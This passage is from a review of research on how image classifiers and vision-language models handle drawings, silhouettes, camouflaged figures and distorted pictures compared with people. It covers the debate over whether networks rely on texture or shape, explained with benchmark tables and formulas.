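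These are upper bounds, because choosing the best crop requires knowing the answer. Enlarging each ImageNet-A picture and keeping only the centre doesn't require this, and it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. (The paper's main table gives 0.21% for the standard crop.) Taesiri and colleagues found that the objects in ImageNet-A and ObjectNet tend to be near the middle of the picture, so a model could improve on either benchmark by giving more weight to the centre, without getting better at recognising unusual forms or poses.

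One proposal is that classifiers improved after 2012 largely by getting better at finding the right region of a picture, and less by describing it better. AlexNet gets 85.2% of ImageNet right when given 36 crops of each picture, more than ResNet-50 gets with one. That fits the proposal, although AlexNet also has 36 chances to be right. Results on sketches fit it less well, since AlexNet gets only 24.4% right with 36 crops, far behind ResNet-50's 41.7%.

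Taesiri and colleagues collected the pictures that CLIP got wrong in all 324 versions into a new benchmark, also called ImageNet-Hard. The best result in the scoreboard excerpt they published with the code was 39.0%, for a very large convolutional network called EfficientNet-L2. CLIP scored about 2%, as expected, since they had chosen pictures it got wrong.

### Do accurate models make human errors?

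None of these scores come with results from people tested under the same conditions. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compares 90 people with 52 models on the same 17 sets of altered pictures, including sketches, silhouettes, cue-conflict images, rotated photographs and several kinds of noise and blur. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a mask pattern that limited further processing, and then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog or chair.

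Two models had higher average accuracy than people across the 17 sets, and CLIP scored just below people. One of the two was a large vision transformer trained on 14 million images, and the other was Noisy Student, a convolutional network trained on 300 million. The size of the training set made more difference than the design of the network. The researchers acknowledge that people might have done better with more time.

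Equal accuracy doesn't mean that two observers see alike, since each could fail on pictures that the other finds easy. Error consistency measures this. It starts with the share of pictures on which two observers are either both right or both wrong, and then allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If the observers' accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is

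$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

and the error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement. Suppose a person and a model are each right on 80 of 100 pictures. By chance they would both be right on 64 and both wrong on 4, so they would agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 76%, the score is (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.25. In that case they share 8 errors, and each makes 12 that the other doesn't. With identical errors the score would be 1, and with no shared errors it would be −0.25, all at the same 80% accuracy. The measure ignores which wrong answer each observer gave, so a person who calls a cat a dog and a model that calls it a boat still count as agreeing.

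On average over the 17 sets, people agreed with one another much more than any model agreed with them. Models were more accurate than people on 12 of the sets, which included noise, rotation, false colour and altered contrast, but the more accurate models did not make more human-like errors there. People were still more accurate on the other five, which were sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and heavily blurred photographs. On those five, more accurate models did make more human-like errors. On sketches, a few models with very large training sets, including CLIP, agreed with people more than with standard networks.

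Models scored higher than people on average across all 17 sets, partly because they did well on noise and odd colours. This average hides the fact that people still did better on most of the pictures that show an object mainly by its form, such as drawings and silhouettes.

Some of the low consistency in the group of 12 arises because a difference in accuracy limits the score. If a model is right on 95% of pictures and a person on 80%, they can agree on at most 85%, which happens when the person misses every picture that the model misses. They would agree on 77% by chance, so the highest possible score is about 0.35. A low score between them is therefore weaker evidence of different ways of seeing than the same score between equally accurate observers.

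Standard networks agreed strongly with one another, whatever their design. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks trained on the same photographs learn the same shortcuts, which are features that happen to predict the label in those photographs. In support, they found that two networks with different designs, both trained on ImageNet, agreed much more than two copies of one network, each trained on different pictures. People learn to see from other material, so a network could match their accuracy and still rely on shortcuts that people don't use.

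### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the web?

CLIP scored 58% on sketches. It may have learned to recognise objects in styles that were not in its training data, or its training data may have included many sketches. The web is full of drawings, logos and clip art, and Li and colleagues cite research that found a large overlap in style between the standard benchmarks and LAION-400M, a collection of web images with captions.

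The LAION-C paper mainly criticises ImageNet-C. The researchers searched LAION for ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found blurred, noisy and badly compressed pictures. They also compared the image collections using a score based on the statistics of a network's internal features. ImageNet-C was about 40 from LAION, while their own benchmark, LAION-C, was about 70 away. When they scored both benchmarks on the same 16 broad categories, models levelled off near the top on ImageNet-C and spread out widely on LAION-C. This last result is weak evidence by itself, because a test can be hard without being unfamiliar, but together the results make a good case that ImageNet-C no longer tests models on unfamiliar images.

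LAION-C applies six artificial distortions, each at five strengths, to ImageNet photographs. Researchers tested 58 vision models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 19 people, who saw each picture for 2.5 seconds. The scores below are averages over the five strengths, and guessing would give 6.25%. The "best model" column gives the highest score for each distortion in the paper's main results table, so its scores come from several models.

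| Distortion | What it does to the photograph | Average person | Best person | Best model | ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mosaic | Rebuilds it from small pictures of matching colour | 50.8% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 28.0% |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and separates the colours | 71.0% | 78.7% | 78.2% | 20.8% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it in short coloured strokes | 43.6% | 55.3% | 58.2% | 18.8% |
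| Geometric shapes | Covers it with up to 1,000 squares, circles and stars | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | Covers it with up to 1,200 scraps of other photographs | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 7.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 53.1% | 63.4% | 98.6% | 23.4% |

The best model, a large vision transformer from the EVA family, averaged 67.5%, and GPT-4o got 54.1%. The best human score was 55.2%, and the human average was 47.0%. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models now match or outperform the best people on pictures unlike anything in the models' training, and call this a paradigm shift.

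The table supports the narrower claim that models and people are close on the first three distortions, and that the models' large lead comes from the other three. Two of those cover most of the object. The stickers hide about 66% of it at the lowest strength and about 92% at the highest. The researchers think that models then get the answer from the visible background, which is more an informed guess than recognition of the object. They also suggest that some models benefited from training in which parts of a picture are hidden and the network fills them in. If so, covered pictures were more familiar to those models than they were meant to be.

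Models that do well on one distortion also don't reliably do well on another. BEiT-v2-L, a vision transformer, scored 43.8% with stickers but only 11.8% with geometric shapes, not far above guessing. The paper claims that the best models now combine many robust strategies, which may be true of those models but isn't true of the field as a whole.

The models' errors again differed from people's. The study's text gives error consistency between models and people as about 0 to 0.4, while a figure caption gives 0.15 to 0.45. No two people saw the same picture, so the study couldn't measure how well people agree with one another. Unequal accuracy also limits the score. When a model is right 97% of the time and people are right 53% of the time, roughly as on the checkerboard, error consistency can't exceed about 0.07.

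LAION-C contains pictures chosen partly because people find them hard. A model can outperform people at recognising objects behind many coloured shapes and still fail to recognise a black outline that a child could name.

### Camouflaged figures

In *ChromouVQA*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) based a test for vision-language models on Ishihara plates, the charts of coloured dots that opticians use to check for colour blindness. They turned 17,100 black-and-white silhouettes into 70,200 camouflaged pictures, in which small dots, polygons, crosses or stars fill both the figure and the background. Only colour separates the two, with no continuous line along the edge, so a viewer has to group the fragments by colour before recognising the shape.

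Nine tasks use these pictures. In the recognition task, the model must read text or a three-digit number, or name one of 134 animals. Other tasks rotate or partly cover the figure, or require the model to solve sums, count shapes, compare sizes or find the odd one out among four quadrants. Ten people answered the same questions. The table shows some of the results, along with accuracy on the plain silhouettes.

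| | Plain silhouettes | Camouflaged recognition | Counting | Odd one out | Mean of nine tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 100% | 89.7% | 97.4% | 87.5% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7% | 1.7% | 52.8% | 31.3% | 18.1% |
| GPT-4o | 77.4% | 19.0% | 19.2% | 36.1% | 20.4% |
| InternVL-2.5-8B | 56.8% | 6.9% | 25.8% | 44.3% | 18.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 60.4% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 27.5% | 6.9% |

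Claude Sonnet 4 named 87% of the plain silhouettes and fewer than 2% of the camouflaged figures in the recognition task. It could evidently recognise many of the shapes but couldn't pick them out from the dots. Some of the low scores probably have another cause. Claude Haiku 3.5 got 1.1% on the odd-one-out task, where guessing among four quadrants would give about 25%. This suggests that it often declined to answer or answered in the wrong form. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

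Zhang and colleagues also tried to teach the missing skill. They trained three of the open models on 10,800 pairs, each made up of a silhouette and its camouflaged version, with an extra penalty:

$$L_{\text{con}} = -\sum_i \log \frac{\exp(x_i^C \cdot x_i^O/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(x_i^C \cdot x_j^O/\tau)}$$

Here $x_i^C$ is the list of numbers by which the model represents camouflaged picture $i$, $x_i^O$ is the list for its silhouette, and $\tau$ is a constant. This is the softmax again, with the silhouettes in the training batch in place of classes. The penalty is small when the model represents a camouflaged camel much as it represents that camel's silhouette, and differently from the other silhouettes.

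With this training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B rose from 6.9% to 61.0% on the nine tasks. Training on the same camouflaged pictures without the extra penalty raised it to 31.7%, so practice accounts for a bit less than half of the gain and matching pictures to silhouettes for the rest. The trained model almost reached human level at finding the odd one out (84.9%) but scored only 47.7% on the recognition task. The model's design evidently allows it to group by colour, even if ordinary training had hardly taught it to.

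### Why do some models do well on silhouettes?

Benchmark results on shape recognition conflict less than they seem to. Zhang and colleagues write that vision-language models excel on clean silhouettes. Classifiers trained on ImageNet do badly on them. In a 2026 comparison of more than 200 networks, even image-text models lost their advantage over conventional ones when only the overall form remained.

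The word "excel" fits only the best models. On plain silhouettes, the 15 models tested without extra training scored from 12.0% to 86.7%, with a median of 49.9%, while people got everything right.

The pictures also differ, because the silhouettes in ChromouVQA include words, numbers and simple geometric shapes as well as animals. The paper gives one score for all of them. The web contains many examples of text like a black "347" on a white page, so a model could get a high score by reading well and recognising simple shapes while remaining mediocre at animals. Without separate scores for the animals, nobody can compare the 86.7% with VGG-19's 12 correct first answers on 40 silhouettes of objects.

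Training data is probably the largest difference. VGG-19 was trained on photographs, whereas models trained on web images have learned from icons, road signs and shadow drawings, often with text nearby that names them. Silhouettes may therefore no longer be unusual for these models. The comparison by Geirhos and colleagues is consistent with this, since silhouettes were among the five sets on which models with more training data came closer to people in both accuracy and errors.

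### Figures hidden in scenes

Another kind of test hides a figure in an ordinary scene. *SemVink* (Li, Cai and Wang, 2025) used an image generator to make 112 such pictures, in which the light and dark areas of a city street or a mountain lake also form a word, a face or an animal. People usually find the figure by stepping back or squinting, which blurs the details and leaves the large pattern.

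Eleven vision-language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, almost never recognised the content hidden in test images. When the researchers asked what else an image might contain, accuracy ranged from 0% to 5.36%. When the question named the hidden content, for instance by asking whether the picture contained a cat silhouette, the best score rose only to 10.71%, although a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%. Prompting the models to zoom out or adjust the contrast made little difference.

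Shrinking the images to between 32 and 128 pixels let the same models find 91% to 100% of the hidden words and objects. The abstract gives a figure of more than 99%, but several models in the results table fall short of that. Changing brightness and contrast to imitate squinting almost always failed.

The models could therefore recognise the figures, but not at the scale they were given. Li, Cai and Wang attribute this to an architecture that favours fine texture over large structure. Their experiment can't separate the effect of architecture from that of training, since ordinary training captions describe a street but not a giant cat formed by its shadows. They adjusted the generator so that people could perceive the figures, but didn't report how often people find them at full size without stepping back.

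More recent work suggests that shrinking is one of several useful changes. Chen and Soydaner (2026), in *Now You See the Hate*, studied pictures that hide slurs and extremist symbols from automatic moderation. They left CLIP unchanged and trained a small add-on to compare each picture with a library of known symbols. Using only the original picture, the system reached 79.5% balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to harmful and harmless pictures. It reached 93.2% when it could also use six altered versions, including a heavily blurred one and three that separated figure from background. For hidden words it relied mostly on the blurred version, and it relied on blur more when the figure was faint.

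Chen and Soydaner also report that using several versions works substantially better than shrinking on the 112 pictures from *SemVink*. Shrinking must have worked less well with the model they used, because scores of 91% to 100% leave little room for a substantial improvement.

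## Do classifiers rely on texture rather than shape?

Many failures on drawings and silhouettes would make sense if networks relied more on texture than on overall shape to recognise objects. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* calls this idea about convolutional neural networks (CNNs) the texture hypothesis. The older view was that a network combines edges into parts and parts into whole objects.

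A network might fail on silhouettes and outlines simply because they are so unlike its training photographs. Poor scores on them therefore can't show which of the two views is right. The researchers saw this problem in their own tests of this kind, so they wanted pictures that still resembled photographs but combined the shape of one object with the texture of another.

### How the cue-conflict test works

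The team collected 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as cat, bottle and truck. They also collected 48 texture pictures, three per category. The animal textures were close-ups of skin or fur. A bottle has little surface pattern, so its texture was a picture of many bottles side by side. The team replaced misclassified pictures until four networks classified every source picture correctly.

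Style transfer then combined an object with a texture. If $F_i(p)$ is the response of filter $i$ of a trained convolutional network at position $p$, the program describes a texture by the numbers

$$G_{ij} = \sum_p F_i(p)\,F_j(p)$$

which record how strongly filters $i$ and $j$ respond together across the whole picture. Because the sum runs over all positions, it keeps the patterns and discards their locations. The program adjusts the pixels of a new picture until its $G_{ij}$ are close to those of, say, elephant skin, while the responses at each position stay close to those for a photograph of a cat.

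The team made five pictures for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, or 1,280 in all. They excluded from the analysis the 80 pictures whose shape and texture came from the same category. Ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 category icons. The team told them that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the team grouped the ImageNet-1k classes into the same 16 categories.

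| Observer | Chose the shape | Chose the texture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The percentages cover only answers that matched one of the two cues. Deeper, wider or more compressed networks also favoured texture, as did one trained on a different photograph collection, Open Images. But the preference isn't built into the design, since a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images gave answers that matched the shape 81% of the time.

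Another ten people who were asked to ignore the shapes and name the textures still showed a substantial shape bias.

### What the shape-bias score leaves out

The percentage in the "shape" column is the *shape bias*:

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture. The calculation ignores answers that match neither, so a network can get a high score while recognising very little. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that names 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as for a model that names 80% of the shapes and 20% of the textures.

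Many answers are discarded. Kim and colleagues ran a range of ImageNet-trained convolutional networks on the 2018 pictures and let them answer with any of the thousand classes. On average, the top answer matched the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21% of the time, so three answers in four matched neither. When the researchers considered only the preselected classes, as the original test does, the figures rose to 20% for shape and 30% for texture.

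They object that this restriction can count a network's wrong answer as right. If a network's first choice for a cat is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", removing "rabbit" from the list makes its answer "cat". The restriction also raises the networks' shape bias, calculated by dividing the averages, from 16% with the full list to 40% with the short one. On these figures, the short list makes the networks look less dependent on texture, so correcting this fault in the test would strengthen the texture hypothesis.

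A network's shape-bias score can rise even as the network gets worse. Kim and colleagues stored the weights of several ResNets at progressively lower numerical precision, which reduced their accuracy on ordinary photographs but raised their shape bias on the cue-conflict pictures. This does not show that the networks had learned more about shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* explains that the score is a ratio, which rises when a network gets better at shape but also when it gets worse at texture.

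### Shading and shadows

Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) give the separate numbers as well as the ratio in *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*. The study came from the laboratory of Nicholas Baker, who led the 2018 silhouette experiments. The researchers started with 100 computer models of solid objects in ten categories, including elephants, butterflies, mugs and bathtubs. They rendered each model in white on a black background from 12 directions and covered every view with each of 100 textures, making 120,000 pictures.

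Each picture had two versions. In the flat version, the texture filled the object's outline evenly, without shading. In the shaded version, the researchers multiplied the texture by the brightness of the white model, so the picture kept the shading of curved surfaces and the shadows that parts of the object cast on each other. Earlier cue-conflict pictures mostly lacked clean shading and shadows, because shading is hard to separate from texture in a photograph.

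The study tested five networks: three ResNet-50s with different training, and two vision transformers called ViT and SWIN. The table gives their average scores.

| Observer and version | Named the shape | Named the texture | Shape bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Networks, flat | 35% | 27% | 56% |
| Networks, shaded | 46% | 19% | about 70% |
| People, flat | 87% | 56% | not measured |
| People, shaded | 92% | about 58% | not measured |

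The networks named the shape in only about a third of the flat pictures, while people named it in 87%. The networks' shape bias on these pictures is 35/(35 + 27), or about 56%, which on its own would suggest a mild preference for shape. Adding shading raised the networks' score by 11 points and people's by about 4, so the networks may have seemed weak on earlier tests partly because the pictures lacked information about three-dimensional form.

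People and networks did different tasks. The 125 students named the shapes in one block of trials and then the textures in another, whereas each network gave one answer per picture, with no instruction about which cue to use. Cutler and colleagues argue that this difference can't explain the gap in shape recognition. Even if every texture answer had counted as a correct shape answer, the networks would have reached about 62%, well below the students' 87%.

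That argument works for accuracy, but the experiment doesn't measure which cue people prefer when they are free to choose. Putting the students' two scores into the formula anyway gives 87/(87 + 56), or 61%. This is only five points above the networks' 56%, although the students named more than twice as many shapes.

A second experiment tested how shading affects recognition in different views. People recognised objects in familiar views, such as an elephant from the side, 95% of the time with or without shading. In awkward views, such as an elephant from behind, shading raised their accuracy from 85% to 94%. Shading helped the networks more in familiar views, where they gained 12 points, than in awkward ones, where they gained 8. Cutler and colleagues infer that people use shading to work out an object's solid form, while the networks treat it as another surface pattern, which helps most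 in views that are common in the training photographs. The inference is reasonable but indirect, since the experiment measured only the answers. People were also already so accurate on familiar views that shading could have added little.

Finally, the researchers retrained only ViT's last layer to name the shapes in the shaded pictures. Its accuracy on these pictures rose from 62% to between 95% and 98%, depending on which views they used. The earlier layers must already have contained usable shape information, but the original last layer gave it too little weight. However, the training and test pictures showed the same 100 models, so ViT could have learned those particular models without learning much about elephants or mugs in general.

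### Was the original test fair?

The ordinary ResNet-50 had a shape bias of 22% in the 2018 study and 56% on Cutler's flat pictures. Its design and training set were the same in both studies, so the difference must come mostly from the pictures and categories. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) make three complaints about the original test that could explain the difference.

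Style transfer carries over colours and pieces of contour along with the surface pattern, so a picture with a "chair" texture may contain recognisable bits of chair. A network that answers "chair" might be using local shape rather than texture.

Another possible explanation is that style transfer covers the whole picture, including the background, while the shape occupies only part of it. A convolutional network combines evidence from every position, which gives the texture class an advantage. Cutler's pictures fit this explanation, because they had no texture outside the object, only a black background. A 2018 control experiment also fits. It used textures cut to the shape of a silhouette, and the networks preferred texture less strongly than in the main test.

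The last complaint is that the answer buttons may have biased people towards shape. Participants had 1.5 seconds to click on an icon, and the icons showed each category as a silhouette. Someone who had just seen a cat made of elephant skin may well have picked the cat-shaped one. Burgert and colleagues used written names in their own experiment, but they didn't repeat the cue-conflict test with them, so the size of this effect is unknown.

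The icons probably don't explain all of people's preference for shape. People may have chosen the shape so often partly because they couldn't tell what the texture was. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both cues in the 2018 pictures, the participants got 78% of the shapes right but only 42% of the textures.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues also object to testing networks on images whose cues conflict. A network can follow one cue over another because it is more conspicuous, even if the network seldom needs that cue to classify ordinary photographs. They therefore proposed weakening one cue at a time and measuring how much accuracy the network loses.

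The researchers took 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 16 categories. To disturb the global shape, they cut each picture into a grid of nine squares and shuffled them. To disturb local shape, they did the same with 36 smaller squares, which breaks up most contours. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but is designed to keep strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people viewed the pictures, each shown for a fifth of a second. They could choose a category by name or click "not clear".

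The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and some of the networks kept.

| Observer | 9 shuffled squares | 36 shuffled squares | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
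| ViT | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced, but only 28% when the picture was cut into 36 pieces. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. With modern training, the same network kept 62% in the 36-piece test, so the convolutional design alone doesn't determine how much a network depends on local shape. CLIP's results were the closest to people's.

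The size of the gap depends on the scoring. A network's answer counted only if the summed probability for the right category was above 50%, which penalises correct answers with lower probabilities. When the researchers instead counted the most probable category as the answer, the standard ResNet-50's score on 36 squares rose from about 28% to 36%, still far below people's 76%.

Losing local shape impaired recognition more than losing texture did for 88% of the thousand ImageNet-1k classes. Exceptions included zebras, spider's webs, guacamole and stone walls, whose surfaces are unusually distinctive. The cues a network relies on also depend on the kind of images it classifies. ResNet-50s trained on aerial and satellite pictures lost much more when texture was reduced, presumably because fields and housing estates look like textures from above. Networks trained on medical images tended to depend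 heavily on colour.

People kept 96.5% of their accuracy with nine squares, but this is weak evidence that they ignore an object's overall form. A ninth of a photograph can contain a whole cat's face, which is enough to tell a cat from a truck. When a picture contains several clues that are each enough to identify the object, removing one reduces accuracy very little, even for a viewer who normally uses it.

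### Did the two treatments do equal damage?

The suppression test has a more basic problem. Its conclusion that local shape matters more than texture depends on the shuffling and the filter being about equally severe. In the researchers' own measurements, a bilateral filter similar to the one in the test left about 52% of the texture signal, while shuffling 36 squares left about 18% of the shape signal. These percentages come from different measures and aren't directly comparable, but they give no reason to think the treatments were equally severe. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that neither treatment removes its cue completely and that shuffling adds block-like edges.

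Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put both treatments on one scale. They described each picture by a fixed set of hand-designed measurements and calculated how well the 16 categories separated. Their measure of separation, $J$, is the spread between the category averages divided by the spread within the categories. The damage done by a treatment is then

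$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{treated}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

where SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. If a treatment reduced $J$ from 4 to 3, for example, its SDI would be 0.25. The researchers then compared blurring, which weakens texture, with a warp that bends the picture as if it were printed on rubber, at strengths that gave similar SDI values.

The result reversed, with all five convolutional networks losing more accuracy under the blur than under the warp. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as stronger reliance on texture than on shape. The vision transformers generally lost less accuracy than the convolutional networks under both treatments.

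The study makes a good case that treatments of unmatched strength can't be used to rank the cues, but its own ranking is also uncertain. The researchers changed the treatments as well as matching their strength. A warp bends contours without breaking them, so it may preserve much of the local shape that shuffling 36 squares destroys. Blur affects contours as well as texture. In a preliminary check, it reduced one measure of contour structure to 79% of its original value and another to 57%. The scale also depends on hand-designed measurements, and a network may use information that they miss.

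### Testing shape and texture in separate pictures

Kim and colleagues took a different approach and put shape and texture cues in separate pictures. Their replacement test, REFINED-BIAS, has 20 categories, ten with a distinctive shape, such as hourglasses and clocks, and ten with a distinctive texture, such as strawberries and cheetahs. For the shape pictures, a program draws an object's contours in white on black, including some inside the object. For the texture pictures, it cuts patches from inside an object, away from its edges, and rearranges them. Each category has 300 pictures.

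The score uses the position of the right answer in the network's full ranking of classes:

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Here $r_i$ is the rank of the correct label for picture $i$, and $N$ is the number of pictures. A correct label ranked first earns 1, second earns 0.5 and hundredth earns 0.01. The researchers calculate this score separately for shape and texture, so a network can score high on both or low on both. When they lowered the numerical precision of the ResNets, both scores fell, as one would expect.

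People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures. Convolutional networks' first answers were correct for an average of 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures. Texture accounted for 49% of the standard ResNet-50's combined sensitivity to shape and texture, compared with a texture preference of 77% on the cue-conflict pictures. Larger models trained on other data, including several of CLIP's type, leaned towards shape.

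Reporting two absolute scores is a clear improvement, but the even split for ResNet-50 results partly from the design. The researchers selected categories with an unusually recognisable shape or texture and made sure that convolutional networks could recognise the pictures. The shape and texture tests also use different objects, such as outlines of hourglasses and patches of strawberry. The comparison therefore shows what a network can recognise from each cue alone, but little about which cue the network would follow if the two disagreed. When the team included less distinctive categories, the preference results became mixed.

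### Which claim survives?

Standard convolutional networks do prefer texture on the 2018 pictures, but that preference is a poor general description of them because the result depends heavily on the test. The standard ResNet-50 strongly favours texture on style-transfer pictures, slightly favours shape on Cutler's flat pictures, and has almost no preference on REFINED-BIAS.

There is better evidence that classifiers rely on local features than that they rely on texture in particular. Fur and short stretches of contour are both local, so Burgert's and Jiang's results differ mainly on which kind of local information matters more. The 2018 paper includes results for a modified ResNet-50 that can use only patches of up to 33 by 33 pixels and can't learn how distant parts fit together. Its top five answers included the correct label for 86.4% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 92.9%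 for the standard ResNet-50. A patch of that size might show fur or an eye, so the result doesn't establish whether texture matters more than shape, but it does show that a network can do well on ImageNet-1k while learning little about whole objects. Models vary a great deal in how much they depend on local features. In the test with 36 shuffled squares, CLIP did about as well as people and EfficientNet did worse than the standard ResNet-50.

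The claim that classifiers are weak at using global shape also holds up, but the cue-conflict test is poor evidence for it. "Shape" in that test includes every contour of the object, even the line of an eyelid, so a network could choose the shape every time by recognising small pieces of it. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy on the shape cue was correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not with accuracy on silhouettes. Better evidence comes from pictures in which the outline is the only useful clue, such as Cutler's flat pictures, and from figures with rearranged parts. *Visual Anagrams* reports that training on stylised images, which greatly raises shape bias, has little or no effect on whether a network can tell apart two objects made of the same pieces.

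## How do classifiers represent visual categories?

When a network labels a drawing of a horse "hook", its layers may never have extracted what makes the drawing look like a horse, or they may have extracted it but the final layers did not use it. Accuracy scores can't distinguish between these failures. Unused information only needs a better route to the output, while missing information requires different training or a different design. When Cutler and colleagues retrained just the last layer of a vision transformer, its accuracy on shaded objects rose sharply, which suggests that at least some of the failures involve unused information. Researchers have to examine the layers themselves to find out how many do.

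### Comparing pictures inside a network

Each layer turns a picture into a long list of numbers, called its activations. One number seldom means much alone, so researchers compare whole lists. Singer, Seeliger and colleagues (2022), in *From photos to sketches*, define the distance between pictures $i$ and $j$ at a given layer as

$$d_{ij} = 1 - r(a_i, a_j)$$

where $a_i$ is the list of activations for picture $i$ and $r$ is the correlation between the two lists. The distance is 0 if the lists rise and fall in perfect step and about 1 if they are unrelated. Their 42 objects form 861 pairs, so each layer yields 861 distances for photographs of the objects and another 861 for drawings of them. The researchers then correlate the two sets of distances. The result is high if objects that lie close together as photographs also lie close together as drawings.

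This method, representational similarity analysis, compares the layout of the photographs with the layout of the drawings, but never the photograph of a dog with the drawing of the same dog. The two layouts can therefore match even if the layer places the drawings in a different region of its activation space. Final layers that had learned where the dog photographs lie would then fail to recognise the dog drawings.

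Singer and colleagues used an odd-one-out task to get a comparable layout for people. Online, 742 people saw three objects at a time, all photographs or all drawings, and clicked on the one that didn't belong, by whatever standard they liked. The similarity of two objects is the proportion of times people rejected the third object when the two appeared together. If a horse and a dog appeared together 40 times and people rejected the third object 30 times, their similarity is 0.75.

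### Photographs, drawings and sketches

The main experiments first appeared in a workshop paper, *The representation of object drawings and sketches in deep convolutional neural networks* (Singer, Seeliger and Hebart, 2020). The 2022 paper added an untrained network and the comparison with people's similarity judgements. A professional artist drew each object twice, once as a line drawing that closely followed the photograph's contours and once as a sketch with distorted contours and proportions. The experiments used VGG-16, which is closely related to the VGG-19 used in the silhouette experiments.

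| Observer | Photographs | Drawings | Sketches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 97% | 96% | 90% |
| VGG-16, ordinary training | 79% | 14% | 2% |
| VGG-16, trained on stylised images | 79% | 50% | 14% |
| VGG-16, later layers retrained on drawings | 86% | 79% | 21% |

The ordinary VGG-16 correctly named one of 42 sketches, but its middle layers arranged photographs and drawings in similar ways. The two arrangements had little in common in the raw pixels. Their similarity rose through the network up to the fourth of its five pooling layers, which summarise neighbouring positions, and then fell steeply. The arrangements of photographs and sketches were less alike throughout, and their similarity was close to zero by the second-to-last layer. The arrangements of drawings and sketches stayed similar to the end of the network.

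With random weights, VGG-16 showed much the same rise in agreement as the trained network, but no fall in the late layers. At the fourth pooling layer, where the trained network peaked, the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Much of the agreement therefore comes from passing any picture through stacked filters, and it doesn't show that the middle layers recognise a drawn horse as a horse. The fall in the late layers must come from training, presumably because those layers adapt to the surfaces and colours of photographs.

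Singer and colleagues also found that the late layers keep some information about what drawings and sketches show. They trained a simple separate classifier to tell man-made from natural objects using only the activations, and it beat chance for both kinds of picture even in the late layers. A classifier trained on drawings also worked on sketches, but one trained on photographs worked on neither, as one would expect if drawings keep some of their structure but lie in a different region. The distinction is crude, though, and straight edges might be enough to make it. The layouts of drawings and sketches also matched people's odd-one-out choices better than chance, though less well than the layout of photographs did.

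As a more direct test, the researchers froze the first ten of VGG-16's 16 layers and retrained the other six on about 51,000 drawings, roughly 50 for each ImageNet-1k class. Accuracy on the test drawings rose from 14% to 79%, close to the retrained network's 86% on photographs. The frozen layers had been trained only on photographs, yet their output was enough for the retrained layers to recognise most of the drawings.

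This supports the "present but unused" explanation for drawings, but the six retrained layers contain about 94% of VGG-16's weights, so the network could have learned a lot about drawings instead of only reusing the features it already had. Repeating the retraining on top of ten layers with random weights would show how much the features learned from photographs contribute, but neither paper reports this control.

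Even the retrained network named only nine of the 42 sketches, and its failure on the rest remains unexplained. Singer and colleagues suggest that looser drawings might have helped, since the retraining set consisted mostly of detailed ones, or that recognising very abstract pictures requires some processing of global shape that such networks lack.

### Where global shape gets lost

The drawings used to test VGG-16 kept the photographs' local contours as well as their overall arrangement, so success on them shows little about whether a network uses global shape. To investigate this, Jarvers and Neumann (2023), in *Shape-selective processing in deep networks*, compared a network's activations for natural images with its activations for silhouettes in which they had degraded either the local or the global shape. They wanted to test two explanations for the conflicting findings in the literature,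 that networks encode only local shape and that higher layers lose some of the shape information encoded in lower ones.

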